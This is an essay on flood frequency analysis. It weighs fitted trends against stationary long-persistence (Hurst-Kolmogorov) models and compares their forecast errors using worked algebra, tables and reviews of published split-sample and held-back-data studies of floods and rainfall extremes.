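The most obvious objection is that H is usually estimated from the very record under dispute. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) tested such estimates on simulated data. With 200 values, the typical error in H was between 0.05 and 0.08, and the estimates tended to be too low. With 1,000 values, the error was about 0.03. A fifty-year flood record should give larger errors than either.

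With an error of 0.08, an H estimated at 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88, and a century of data could be equivalent to as many as 13 independent years or as few as 3. Short records also tend to hide persistence, because other statistics are biased too. Koutsoyiannis's formulas for n = 100 and H = 0.9 imply that the usual estimate of the standard deviation is 22% too low, and that the usual estimate of the correlation between years a decade apart is 79% too low.

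Critics of fitted trends can answer with evidence from longer records and many rivers. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues claimed in 2009 that most long geophysical records show long-term persistence. The evidence for ordinary rivers is weaker. Richard Vogel and co-workers examined US streamflow records in 1998 and, assuming that all the correlation came from long-term persistence, found H between about 0.8 and 0.9 for the middle half of them. But they also found that the records were so short that short-memory models could explain the correlations equally well. Proxies such as tree rings extend a record backwards but distort it. A study of rainfall summarised in *Persistence in Complex Systems* (2022) found that instrumental records are too short to establish long-term behaviour, and that proxies usually understate persistence or, if their time resolution is low, overstate it.

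A levee has to withstand flood peaks, but the Nilometer series gives yearly minimum levels, the Boeoticos Kephisos series gives yearly totals, and the longest climate series are temperatures. A high H for a river's yearly total is some reason to suspect persistence in its largest floods, but H need not be the same for both.

### Real trends that look like persistence

A real trend raises the estimate of H. Suppose that a hundred years of floods are independent apart from a steady rise of 2 cubic metres per second a year, again with a standard deviation of 100 around the line. The yearly values have a standard deviation of about 115. Averaging over ten years reduces the noise but barely affects the rise, so the ten-year averages still have a standard deviation of about 66. On Koutsoyiannis's plot, the line through these two points has a slope of about −0.25, which gives an estimate of H =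 0.75 even though the series has no persistence.

*Long-term persistence and multifractality of river runoff records* warns that uncorrelated data with a trend can look long-term correlated under some methods, and that stationary data with long-term correlations can stay above or below average for so long that they appear to have a trend.

The Boeoticos Kephisos result is weaker than it looks, because the simulations that made the trend look ordinary used an H estimated from the record with the trend still in it. This biased the test towards finding nothing unusual. Koutsoyiannis points out that if the analyst first subtracts the trend, the persistence disappears and the slope returns to about −0.5. He offers this as proof that trends and persistence are closely related, but a supporter of trends could conclude instead that one straight line accounts for everything H = 0.78 was supposed to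 explain.

The best response is the Nilometer record, which is good evidence that natural rivers produce long, temporary trends. Between about 700 and 780 the Nile's levels fell much as the Greek river's runoff did, and after 780 they rose again. The 663-year record has many such swings, which no single trend line could account for. Whether the decline in Greece is also temporary remains an open question.

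A high H does not show that a process is stationary, even when the record is long. In 1974 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš simulated series whose mean changed over time, some by a fixed rule and others at random. All of them behaved as Hurst had described, although only the random kind could be stationary. Estimates of H near or above 1 are also hard to interpret. A stationary Hurst-Kolmogorov process needs H below 1, and some researchers have taken a higher estimate as proof of nonstationarity. *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools* (Koutsoyiannis, 2008) lists this among the common misuses of statistics.

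### Persistence as a forecast

Forecasting with a Hurst-Kolmogorov process also requires assumptions about the future. The formula for the variance of averages must hold at time scales longer than the record, and σ and H must stay constant. The model also implies an eventual return to the long-run mean, whereas a fitted line implies that the change will continue, and fifty years of flood records cannot confirm either.

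Assuming persistence is more cautious in that it produces wider forecasts. For the 30-year average runoff of the Boeoticos Kephisos, Koutsoyiannis found an uncertainty range of about 50% of the mean under the classical model and about 200% under the Hurst-Kolmogorov model. He counts the extra width as a merit because he thinks the classical range understated the uncertainty. Athens has used the approach to manage its reservoirs since 2000, and he cites the adequate water supply for the 2004 Olympics as a sign that it works, though one good summer is weak evidence. A very wide forecast is also hard to contradict, so its success has to be judged by whether a narrower one would have failed.

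If persistence is strong enough, decades of data contain little information about the long-run mean. Koutsoyiannis fitted a Hurst coefficient of H = 0.99 to monthly temperatures of the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 2009. At that value, thirty years of monthly readings contain about as much information on the long-run mean as 1.1 independent readings. A planner who accepted such a model for floods could still forecast the next few years from the recent ones, but would have almost no basis for estimating the long-run mean.

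A stationary model also leaves about equal room for floods above and below the long-run mean, whatever the planner believes about warming. If the planner has good physical reasons to expect an increase, the extra variance covers part of it, but the rest of the allowance goes to lower floods instead.

Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, begin with a simulated river whose parameters never change but whose recent past shows a long trend. They add that temporary changes become relevant to engineers when they last for decades, the typical time scale of engineering works. If high flows last for the whole life of a levee, the people behind it face the higher flood risk even though the process is stationary.

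### How much a longer record would help

The Nilometer record shows that years on the Nile are not independent, and a test that assumes independent years can be badly wrong on any river. A record does give the size of a past change fairly reliably, as the close agreement among Cohn and Lins's estimates of warming shows. It is much harder, though not always impossible, to tell whether the change is part of a trend or a slow fluctuation. With the slope of 2 and standard deviation of 100 used above, the estimated slope would reach two standard errors after about 49 years if years were independent, and after about 83 years if H = 0.8. With H = 0.8 and a slope of 1, it would take about 147 years, which is longer than most flood records. These figures assume that H is known, and uncertainty about H would increase them.

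Evidence from outside the record can rule out some explanations for an apparent trend. Koutsoyiannis and a colleague fed measured rainfall into a hydrological model of the Boeoticos Kephisos basin, and the model reproduced the decline in the river's runoff. This established that runoff fell because rainfall fell, which rules out causes such as a change in land use but leaves the decline in rainfall unexplained.

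A proposed cause can fit the dates of a change and still be wrong. The Nile's flows dropped at the start of the twentieth century, just as the first Aswan dam was filling in 1902 and 1903, and some people blamed the dam. Klemeš showed that they were wrong by pointing out that rainfall had dropped at about the same time across much of tropical Africa and the West Indies, where the dam could have had no effect. No statistical test on the Nile flows alone could have revealed the mistake.

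## What an extra parameter costs a forecast

Including a real trend in a model can make its forecasts worse. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis describe the choice of model as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model that leaves out a real trend is biased, because its forecasts miss in the same direction on average. A model that includes the trend has more parameters to estimate, so its forecasts vary more from one possible record to the next. The two researchers add that this extra variance can make flood defences more expensive. For a straight-line trend, simple algebra shows which model has the smaller total error.

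### Counting parameters

Hydrologists often fit annual floods with the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which adds a shape parameter ξ to the two parameters of the Gumbel distribution:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

As ξ approaches zero, the GEV distribution becomes the Gumbel distribution. A stationary GEV model has three parameters. A linear trend in the location, μ(t) = a + bt, adds a fourth, and a steady rate of change in the scale adds a fifth.

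Errors in some of these parameters affect the forecast more than errors in others. Under the Gumbel distribution the 1-in-100-year flood is μ + 4.6σ, so an error in the yearly change of the scale shifts the design flood 4.6 times as far as an equal error in the slope of the location. The shape matters even more. With μ = 500 and σ = 100, the 1-in-100-year flood is 960 cubic metres per second if ξ is 0, but 1,084 if ξ is 0.1 and 1,255 if ξ is 0.2. An error of 0.1 in the shape therefore moves the design flood further than fifty years of the trend in the earlier example. *An Integration and Assessment of Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge Statistical Behavior* (2018) reports that, for storm surges at Norfolk, Virginia, the model with a changing shape parameter consistently had the widest range for the 100-year surge.

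### The trade for a straight line

Suppose that the floods follow

x(t) = α + βt + ε(t),

where t counts years from the middle of the record. The errors ε(t) are independent from year to year, and σ now stands for their standard deviation rather than for the scale parameter. The engineer wants to predict the mean flood at a distance of d years from the middle.

The constant model predicts the average of the n recorded floods. This average estimates the mean at the middle of the record, so it misses the later mean by βd. It also has a sampling error with variance σ²/n. The expected squared error is

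constant: β²d² + σ²/n.

The fitted line passes through the same average at the middle of the record and then rises or falls at the estimated slope. It has no bias, but the estimated slope has a variance of σ²/Sxx, where Sxx = n(n² − 1)/12 is the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle. At distance d, the slope's error counts d times over, which gives

line: σ²/n + σ²d²/Sxx.

Both models share the term σ²/n, and the remaining terms both contain d². When the engineer compares them, d cancels, and the constant model wins whenever

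|β| < σ/√Sxx.

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated slope. If the true slope is smaller than that, the engineer should ignore the trend even though it exists. A longer horizon multiplies the error from omitting the slope and the error from estimating it by the same factor, so it widens the gap between them but never changes which is smaller.

Statisticians have proved a more general result. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) reports a condition under which a linear model that omits several true predictors still forecasts better than the complete one. When time is the only omitted predictor, the condition reduces to the threshold above. Leaving predictors out improves forecasts when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is small, or the predictors are closely correlated. Flood records are usually noisy and often short.

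Doubling the length of the record cuts the threshold by a factor of nearly three, from about 0.028σ a year with 25 years of data to 0.0098σ a year with 50.

### Fifty years of floods, thirty years ahead

With a fifty-year record, a forecast for thirty years after its end is a forecast at d = 54.5. The engineer can also compromise with an updated stationary model, which uses the fitted trend to estimate conditions at the end of the record and then holds them constant. The name comes from *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, a comparison of forecasts on 1,250 US flood records. Its squared error has a bias of 30 years' worth of slope and a slope error that counts only 24.5 times over:

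updated: β²(30)² + σ²/n + σ²(24.5)²/Sxx.

The table gives root-mean-square errors, the square roots of these expected squared errors.

| True slope per year | Constant model | Fitted line | Updated stationary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005σ | 0.31σ | 0.55σ | 0.32σ |
| 0.01σ | 0.56σ | 0.55σ | 0.41σ |
| 0.02σ | 1.10σ | 0.55σ | 0.66σ |

The fitted line has the same error, 55, in every row because it is unbiased whatever the slope. The bottom row is the earlier example, in which floods rise by 2 cubic metres per second a year with a standard deviation of 100. The constant model's error there is 110, so the general argument against extra parameters leads to the wrong choice for that river if the trend continues. With a slope of 0.5, the constant model would be better, with an error of 31.

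The updated model does best between those cases, for slopes from about 0.0053σ to 0.016σ a year. It makes the same forecast as a line with 45% of the estimated slope. The ideal fraction is β²/(β² + s²), where s is the standard error of the slope, or 51% for a slope of 0.01σ. Computing it exactly requires knowing β, but roughly halving the estimated slope is a reasonable guess when the slope and its standard error are probably of similar size.

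Almost all of the line's error comes from estimating the slope. If the engineer knew the slope, the error would be only 0.14σ. Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, found the same ordering when they simulated estimates of the 100-year flood 25 and 50 years ahead. A model with a known slope had the smallest error, though they thought it unlikely that anyone would know the true trend. They recommended estimating the slope, instead of assuming stationarity, only for trends of at least 0.5% a year. This roughly agrees with the formula, since 0.0098σ is 0.49% of the mean if annual floods have a standard deviation of half their mean. The agreement is partly luck, because they used a different distribution and scored the 100-year flood rather than the mean. They also found that assuming stationarity, using only the latest 30 years, and adding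 a safety factor of, say, 25% often gave poor estimates.

Adding more than one parameter sometimes improves a forecast. In *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows*, Hecht, Barth and colleagues (2022) generated artificial records that resembled those of US rivers. They found that modelling trends in both the typical flood and its variability was worthwhile for some realistic changes. Such models were least suited to records with positive skew and growing variability.

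### Choosing with a significance test

A fitted trend forecasts better than no trend once the true slope exceeds one standard error of its estimate. Engineers don't know the true slope, so they often fit a trend only if it is statistically significant, which at the 5% level requires an estimated slope of about two standard errors.

When the true slope is 2, the test misses the trend in nearly half of all fifty-year records, as calculated earlier. In nearly all of those records, the fitted line would still have given the better forecast, because its slope is closer to 2 than zero is.

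Slopes that pass a significance test are also exaggerated on average. Suppose the true slope equals its standard error, about 1 cubic metre per second a year. A fifty-year record shows a significant rise about one time in six, and in those records the estimated slope averages about 2.5. An engineer who extends only significant trends would overshoot the mean flood thirty years ahead by about 80 cubic metres per second on average.

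This is a concern for regional studies that screen rivers in this way. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) started from 153 streamgages with significant trends or abrupt changes, and found its time-based regression suitable at 137 of them. The records had a median length of 81 years, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

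### Persistence and trends that stop

The calculation so far assumes independent years. With long-term persistence the rule is the same, but the standard error of the slope is larger. For fifty years and H = 0.8 it is about 0.018σ, so the slope of 0.02σ in the earlier example is only just above the threshold. Thirty years ahead, the errors in the mean of the process are 118 cubic metres per second for the constant model, 110 for the line and 88 for the updated model. Persistence therefore removes most of the line's advantage over the constant model, even though the trend is real.

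The calculation also assumed that the trend continues. The next table keeps independent years and a slope of 2 during the record, and changes only what happens afterwards. Errors are again for forecasts thirty years ahead, in cubic metres per second.

| What the trend does after the record | Constant model | Fitted line | Updated stationary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 110 | 55 | 66 |
| Stops | 51 | 82 | 28 |
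| Reverses at the same rate | 18 | 132 | 66 |

If the trend stops, the line does worse than the constant model, and if the trend reverses, the line is worse by a factor of seven. The updated model has the smallest worst-case error.

If a trend will either continue or stop, extending the line gives a lower average squared error than the updated model only when the probability that the trend continues is above about 82%. The line has a lower error than the constant model when that probability is above about 31%. These thresholds assume the engineer already knows the trend is real. If the record might contain only a slow fluctuation, the engineer would need to be still more confident before extending the line.

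### Why a better fit does not show a better forecast

Overfitting means fitting a model to the chance variation in a record as well as to its lasting features. A line always fits a record at least as well as a constant, because a constant is a line with zero slope. In fifty independent values with no trend, a fitted line explains about 2% of the variance on average, and 8% or more in one record out of twenty. If the values have long-term persistence with H = 0.8, the average is roughly 9%.

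Adding a quadratic term to the line almost always improves the fit again, and never worsens it, but it makes the forecast much worse. For a fifty-year record with a standard deviation of 100 and no trend, the root-mean-square error in the mean forecast thirty years past the end of the record is 14 for a constant, 55 for a line and 217 for a parabola.

Shmueli found that researchers in many fields confuse how well a model explains data with how well it predicts. Ecologists and economists had inferred predictive power from R², the share of variance that a model explains in the data used to fit it. Even information related to the outcome may not improve predictions. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, the eventual winners found that data on actors and directors carried a real signal but did not improve their best models.

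Some criteria for choosing between models penalise extra parameters. For a fifty-year record, the Akaike information criterion keeps a slope if its estimate exceeds about 1.4 standard errors, and the Bayesian information criterion requires about 2. Both are calculated from the fit to the record, so they don't show whether the trend will continue after the record ends.

*Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) applied such criteria to flood levels at tide gauges. The more complex models generally scored somewhat worse, but Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by how well the data support it, still gave two nonstationary models roughly 20 to 30% of the weight each. An engineer who uses only the top-scoring model ignores the data's support for the others.

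### Three rivers with confidence intervals

The best-known case against fitting trends to floods on these grounds is Serinaldi and Kilsby's *Stationarity is undead*. They added confidence intervals to the estimates for three rivers that other researchers had used to illustrate nonstationary methods: Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, North Carolina; the Red River of the North in North Dakota and Minnesota; and Assunpink Creek in Trenton, New Jersey. They also pointed out how much of each model's structure the analyst had chosen subjectively.

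*Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records*, an earlier analysis of Little Sugar Creek, modeled the parameters of the flood distribution as smooth curves over time. Such curves can describe changes in both the mean and the variance. But each curve uses several parameters, and its shape within the record gives little guidance about later decades.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Design Floods under Nonstationary Conditions* developed three ways to compute confidence intervals for the design flood at Assunpink Creek. The delta method approximates the interval from how sensitive the design flood is to each parameter. The bootstrap refits the model to many simulated records. The profile likelihood method includes every design flood value that the data do not clearly contradict. All three assume that the GEV distribution and the chosen form of the trend are right.

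Even then the intervals are wide. In the earlier example, the fitted trend gave a 1-in-100-year flood of 1,060 cubic metres per second fifty years ahead. The uncertainty in the location parameter alone is about 150 either way, so the interval runs from about 910 to 1,210 and includes today's figure of 960.

Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that inferring a model's structure from the data adds uncertainty, so the resulting nonstationary model may be no more credible or accurate than a stationary one. A wrong structure can also produce physically absurd results. For example, if the scale parameter starts at 100 and a fitted line lowers it by 1 each year, the model has no variation between floods after a century.

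They also urged care in using return periods and the risk of failure, which is the chance that a structure fails at some point during its life. Over fifty years, the levee built for 960 has a 39% risk of being overtopped at least once if nothing changes, and a 58% risk if floods rise by 2 a year. If that slope has a standard error of about 1, the risk ranges from 39% to 81% within two standard errors of the estimate, so a planner who quotes only 58% leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

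They considered a stationary model more coherent and reliable for real design problems when the model's structure is uncertain. They accepted a nonstationary model if further evidence identifies a well-defined deterministic mechanism that will hold for the whole life of the structure being designed. The three rivers also cannot show how often a fitted trend fails to help, because others had picked them as illustrations.

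A nonstationary model does not always produce a wider interval than a stationary one. At Norfolk, the averaged models had a wider range than the stationary model when the covariate was global temperature or sea level, but a narrower one when it was time or the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects winter storms. The central estimate of the 100-year surge in 2065 rose by 4 to 23 centimetres, depending on the covariate. The choice of covariate is also uncertain, and an interval calculated with a single covariate does not include that uncertainty.

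### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

A stationary model can give a narrow interval because it leaves out the largest source of error. In the fifty-year example, with a slope of 2 and independent years, the constant model's 95% interval for the mean flood is about 30 cubic metres per second either way. Thirty years ahead, the true mean is on average 109 above the centre of that interval, so the interval almost never contains it. The fitted line's interval is about 110 either way and contains the true mean 95% of the time, if the trend continues.

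Allowing for persistence, as Serinaldi and Kilsby advise, widens the constant model's interval but does not correct its centre. With H = 0.8 the interval would be about 90 either way, which would still fall short of the true mean in most records. The trend also appears as extra scatter in the constant model, which raises the estimated standard deviation from 100 to about 104 and adds about 13 to the estimated 1-in-100-year flood. This offsets a little of the shortfall in the mean.

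The opposite mistake is to fit a trend and then treat its estimated parameters as exact. For a flood-prone river in Nepal, *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* (2020) estimated a 100-year river level more than 1.5 metres (16%) higher under a nonstationary model than under a stationary one, with a wider interval. Ignoring parameter uncertainty lowered the expected river level, so an engineer who ignores it will tend to build too low under either model.

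The formulas above also bear on a question Milly and colleagues asked their critics in 2015, whether planners should ignore the uncertainty that climate change adds. The constant model has less variance only because it treats the slope as known to be exactly zero.

Milly and colleagues proposed combining the flood record with climate theory, models and expert opinion. Suppose this outside evidence gives an unbiased estimate of the slope with a standard error of 1, about as precise as the fifty-year record. Weighting the two estimates by their precision reduces the error thirty years ahead from 55 to 41. But if the outside estimate has a bias of 2 a year, the error rises to 67. Combining them gives a smaller error than the record alone as long as the bias is below about 1.4 a year.

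The two sides disagree about how large that bias is likely to be. Yu and colleagues consider the output of global climate models "nearly useless" for flood frequency in small river basins. Milly and colleagues acknowledged that replacing established methods with untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure. For planners who can't assign probabilities, they suggested using extreme scenarios from the projections to find out where a water system would fail.

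Squared error is also a questionable measure for designing a levee, because it penalizes a levee that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The US Geological Survey distinguishes the two errors because overestimating floods leads to excessive costs, while underestimating them endangers the public. When a rising trend is exactly at the threshold, the constant model and the line have the same root-mean-square error of 55, but the constant model's forecast is too low in nearly every record and the line's is too low in about half. If floods are falling, the constant model's forecast is nearly always too high, so its errors waste money rather than endanger the public.

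## Forecasts tested on data held back from the fit

A split-sample test fits each model to part of an old record and scores its forecasts on the rest. A hundred years of flood records can show whether a rise in the first fifty years continued through the next fifty, though not whether it will continue after that. Hydrologists have long tested models of river flow this way but have seldom applied the method to trends.

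### Half of every flood record

In *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017) split each of 1,250 US records of annual peak flow in half. They fitted a log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US national guidelines prescribe for floods, to the first half of each record. Under this distribution, the logarithms of the flows follow a skewed bell curve, described by its mean, standard deviation and skew. They estimated these three parameters with Bayesian inference, which gives a probability to each possible set of values instead of picking one best set.

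They then forecast the second half of each record with a stationary model, a nonstationary model that extends the trend, and the updated stationary model, which stops the trend at the end of the first half.

The stationary forecasts did best overall, and the extended trend was rarely the best of the three. But where people or other physical causes had altered the watershed during the first half of the record, the updated stationary model did much better than the other two. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such places.

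This ranking agrees with the arithmetic for a straight-line trend. Suppose a hundred-year record with independent years is split in half. The stationary model has the smallest expected squared error in the mean flood over the held-back fifty years if the true slope is below about 0.0056 standard deviations a year. The extended line is best only if the slope is above about 0.015 and continues, and the updated model is best in between. For a river whose annual floods have a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres per second, the two limits are 0.56 and 1.5 cubic metres per second a year. The stationary model's success therefore suggests that most of the rivers had slopes near or below the lower limit, or that steeper slopes did not last. The comparison is rough, since real floods are skewed and may be persistent.

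The result for altered watersheds also makes sense if the alterations tend to finish. A new suburb or dam moves floods to a different level and then has little further effect. In the earlier example, when the trend stopped at the end of the record, the updated model's error was about a third of the line's and just over half of the constant model's. Luke and colleagues did not need to know when each town stopped growing to get their result, but a planner would need to know that to rely on it.

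The USGS study of the north-central United States applies the same idea by adjusting estimates of the 1-in-100-year flood to 2020 conditions, using either time or a climate variable to describe the change. The two methods gave similar results where both were applicable. Too few floods have happened since 2020 to check the estimates.

### Thirty years of rainfall at a time

A single split tests the models only once on each river, and the outcome may depend on where the record is divided. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis (2020), in *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes*, reduced this dependence by moving the split. They summarised the result in their subtitle, "Better classic than trendy". They thanked Robert Hirsch, one of the seven who had declared stationarity dead, and the paper's other reviewer for comments that led to substantial improvements.

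They collected 60 daily rainfall records, each covering more than 150 years, and calculated four numbers for every year: the largest daily rainfall, the total, the average on wet days and the share of dry days. They then chose a year in the past, forecast the following 30 years using only data up to that year, and repeated this one year later each time until the record ran out. An unbroken record of 150 years gives about 90 forecasts, but neighbouring forecasts share nearly all their data, and only four 30-year forecast periods fit in the record without overlapping.

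The observer has four models to choose from. The local mean is the average of the latest 30 years, and the local trend is a straight line fitted to them. The global mean and the global trend use all the years known so far. For each forecast, Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis calculated the root-mean-square error against the yearly values. The table gives the average error over all forecasts and stations, in millimetres.

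| Yearly quantity | Local mean | Global mean | Global trend | Local trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest daily rainfall | 16.00 | 16.05 | 16.73 | 18.76 |
| Total rainfall | 149 | 154 | 155 | 175 |
| Average rainfall on a wet day | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.20 |

The local trend had the largest error in every row. It was also the least reliable, since for yearly totals its error varied about twice as much between forecasts as the local mean's. Fitting the line with methods less sensitive to single extreme years did not help.

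If years are independent and there is no trend, a line fitted to 30 years and extended for another 30 should have an error about 19% larger than a forecast that uses the average of the same 30 years. For the largest daily rainfall and for the yearly total, the line's error was actually 17% larger. On average, the slope fitted to one 30-year period was close to useless for forecasting the next.

The global trend was much less harmful, only 4% worse than the global mean for the largest daily rainfall, because a longer record gives a better estimate of the slope and smooths out temporary swings. In Prague, which has 211 years of data, the forecasts from the global trend gradually approached those from the means but were still slightly worse at the end.

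For yearly totals, the 30-year average forecast about 3% better than the average of the long record. If years were independent, the long average should have done slightly better, so this suggests that rainfall changes slowly enough for recent decades to be a better guide than distant ones. That is some support for updating a model, even for people who refuse to extend a trend. It isn't a reason to discard the older floods, because 30 years may be enough to estimate an average but far too few to estimate a 1-in-100-year flood, as Yu and colleagues often found.

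Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis repeated the test on artificial data. They generated five stationary series of 10,000 values, with Hurst coefficients (H) from 0.6 to 0.99. They also cut these series into pieces of 100 and 1,000 values. The local mean always beat the local trend. In the pieces of 100 values, the global trend also did badly because it could fit a temporary swing and extend it. The local mean beat the global mean when the series was long and H was above 0.7.

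These series contained no real trend, so a trend model could not have ranked first by capturing one. They show that persistence alone can produce the ranking found in the rainfall records. But the 19% figure shows that independent years can produce much of it too, so the ranking is not evidence that rainfall is persistent.

### Results on the other side

Several studies report that nonstationary models describe or predict extremes better than stationary ones. The most detailed are by the statistician Holger Rootzén and co-workers, who studied the largest daily rainfall of each year in the northeastern United States. *Rainfall trends in the USA*, by Rootzén, Olafsdottir and colleagues, used 333 stations with at least 60 years of data and let the frequency of heavy rainstorms depend on northern hemisphere temperature, smoothed to remove year-to-year variation. At many stations the frequency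 rose by more than 150% for each degree of warming, while the sizes of individual storms showed little sign of a trend. A 150% rise makes storms above a given high level 2.5 times as frequent, so the 1-in-100-year storm becomes roughly a 1-in-40-year storm.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, scored this model against three others. One was a Gumbel distribution and one was a GEV distribution, both without a trend. The other was a GEV distribution whose location parameter followed temperature. A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution and the value that occurred and returns a number. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to that value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution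 and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Both scoring rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true distribution. Under both, the two models with a temperature trend scored better than the two without, and the frequency model scored best.

The description of this rainfall comparison doesn't mention held-back years. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues appear to have scored the models on the same data used to fit them, which nearly always favors a model with an extra parameter. The published scores allow a rough correction. Adding a temperature trend to the GEV location improved the logarithmic score by 0.021 a year, or about 1.3 over 60 years. A spurious trend would improve the total by about 0.5 on average. Subtracting 1 for the extra parameter, as the Akaike criterion does, leaves the trend a small net gain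 of about 0.3.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also made a check that does not depend on such corrections. They shuffled the temperatures between years and compared the frequency model's scores on the shuffled and original data. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so they are equally free to fit noise. The model scored better with the original temperatures, which is good evidence that heavy rain rose with temperature over the record. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because all the scored years were within the period used for fitting.

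A *Journal of Hydrology* study by Mengzhu Chen and colleagues, which received more public attention, compared ways of modelling changing floods in 161 UK catchments. Envirotec reported it under the headline *Nonstationary models help better predict floods, says group*. Chen's group recommended fractional polynomials, which are curves built from several powers of a variable, such as its square root or its reciprocal. According to Envirotec, the group found these the most flexible, effective and user-friendly of the models. Flexibility helps a curve fit a record, but it can make forecasts beyond that record much worse, as the parabola in the previous section showed. The headline's claim about prediction therefore needs a test on held-back data. Envirotec describes a comparison on historical floods and mentions no such test.

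Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025), in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, tested three models of each year's largest daily rainfall at 181 stations on the western Gulf Coast of the United States, using records from between 1889 and 2022. They fitted the models to the odd years and scored them on the even years, then did the reverse. The first model was stationary and shared information between neighbouring stations. The second also shared information but let the location and scale parameters depend on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. The third used carbon dioxide too, but treated each station separately.

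The quantile score in the table's last row applies to the forecast 100-year rainfall. A year above that level scores 0.99 times the excess, and a year below it scores 0.01 times the shortfall. Lower values are better in all three rows.

| Score on held-back years | Stationary, shared | Carbon dioxide, shared | Carbon dioxide, each station alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (sign reversed) | 1.932 | 1.950 | 1.990 |
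| CRPS | 0.255 | 0.257 | 0.281 |
| Quantile score, 100-year rainfall | 0.1027 | 0.1018 | 0.1508 |

The two models that shared information across stations almost tied. The stationary one was slightly better on the general scores, and the carbon dioxide model was about 1% better on the 100-year level. The single-station model was clearly the worst, with a 100-year score almost 50% higher than the others'. With half the years removed, some stations had only 15 values to fit. Lu and colleagues did not include a stationary model for single stations, so we can't tell from the table how much of its worse performance came from the trend and how much from treating each station alone.

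The near-tie is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues estimated that return levels in the region rose by 10 to 35% between 1940 and 2022. If that is right, leaving out a large change barely worsened the stationary model's scores.

Alternate years are also an easy test for a trend, because each held-back year has neighbours on both sides in the fitted data and the model only has to interpolate. In a hundred-year record with independent years, the squared error of a fitted line is about 0.04 times the variance when the tester holds back every other year, and about 0.28 times the variance when the second half is held back. Holding back alternate years therefore removes most of the error that comes from estimating a slope. It also gives the model the actual carbon dioxide concentration for every year, which someone forecasting the 2070s would have to guess.

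*Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) uses a similar design. It divides the calendar into three sets, each containing every third month, and combines these with groups of locations to make 12 blocks. It then leaves out one block at a time. The sets are designed to contain the same long-term change. This is a sensible way to choose between descriptions of the past, but it doesn't test the model on a decade later than the data used to fit it.

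Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, looked for a single abrupt change in each of 84 US flood records longer than a hundred years. Where they found one, they split the record there and fitted a log-Pearson Type III distribution to each part. Depending on the region and the type of site, the parts gave better estimates than the whole record for floods up to the 1-in-25-year event. At most of the sites with little human disturbance, the later part gave the largest flood estimates, which they attribute to climate. At several disturbed sites, the earlier part gave larger estimates.

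Berton and Rahmani measured how well each distribution described the piece of the record it was fitted to, so this was not a forecast either. Like the updated stationary model, their method uses recent conditions without extending any trend. Cutting a record leaves fewer floods from which to estimate the rare ones, as the 25-year limit illustrates.

These results are compatible with those of Luke and colleagues and of Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis, because extremes can have changed with warming over the past century even if a slope fitted to the first part of a record forecasts the rest badly. None of the comparisons on this side that describe their method shows a fitted trend forecasting later decades better than a stationary model.

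### Which decades the tests held back

As the climate warms, trend models may perform differently than they did in the past. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis checked for such a change by comparing forecasts for 1900–1929, 1930–1959, 1960–1989 and 1980–2009, each based on the 30 years immediately before it. They had enough data from 52 stations for yearly maxima and 51 for the other quantities. The local trend did best for 1960–1989, and no better for 1980–2009 than for earlier periods.

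The slope for that latest period came from 1950–1979, when global temperature changed little for most of the time. The test therefore shows that a line fitted before the recent warming did not help to forecast the decades of warming. It cannot show how well a line fitted to 1980–2009 will forecast 2010–2039, because that period is not over. Splitting a record in half has the same problem. With a flood record from 1915 to 2014, the trend would be fitted to the years through 1964, before most of the warming.

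The stationary model had the harder task in these tests because it had to forecast warmer decades from cooler ones. It still did well, which suggests that warming had a small effect on most of these records compared with the variation from year to year. Physics would lead us to expect a small effect over 30 years, and an effect of that size barely changes the scores.

Suppose that the largest daily rainfall of the year averages 50 mm at some station, with a standard deviation of 15.7 mm, which matches the errors in the rainfall table. If heavy rain increases as fast as water vapour, by about 7% per degree, and the world warms by 0.2 °C a decade, the average rises by 0.07 mm a year. A trend fitted to 30 years of data forecasts better than the average of those years only if the true slope is at least about 0.33 mm a year. The fitted trend would therefore forecast worse than the average here,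 even though the real trend continues. Ignoring the trend would add only about 0.15 mm to the average's forecast error of 16 mm.

The 4.2% rise over 30 years would matter more to an engineer than its effect on the score suggests. If all the yearly maxima at this station grow by that much, the old 1-in-100-year rainfall becomes a 1-in-72-year one under the Gumbel distribution.

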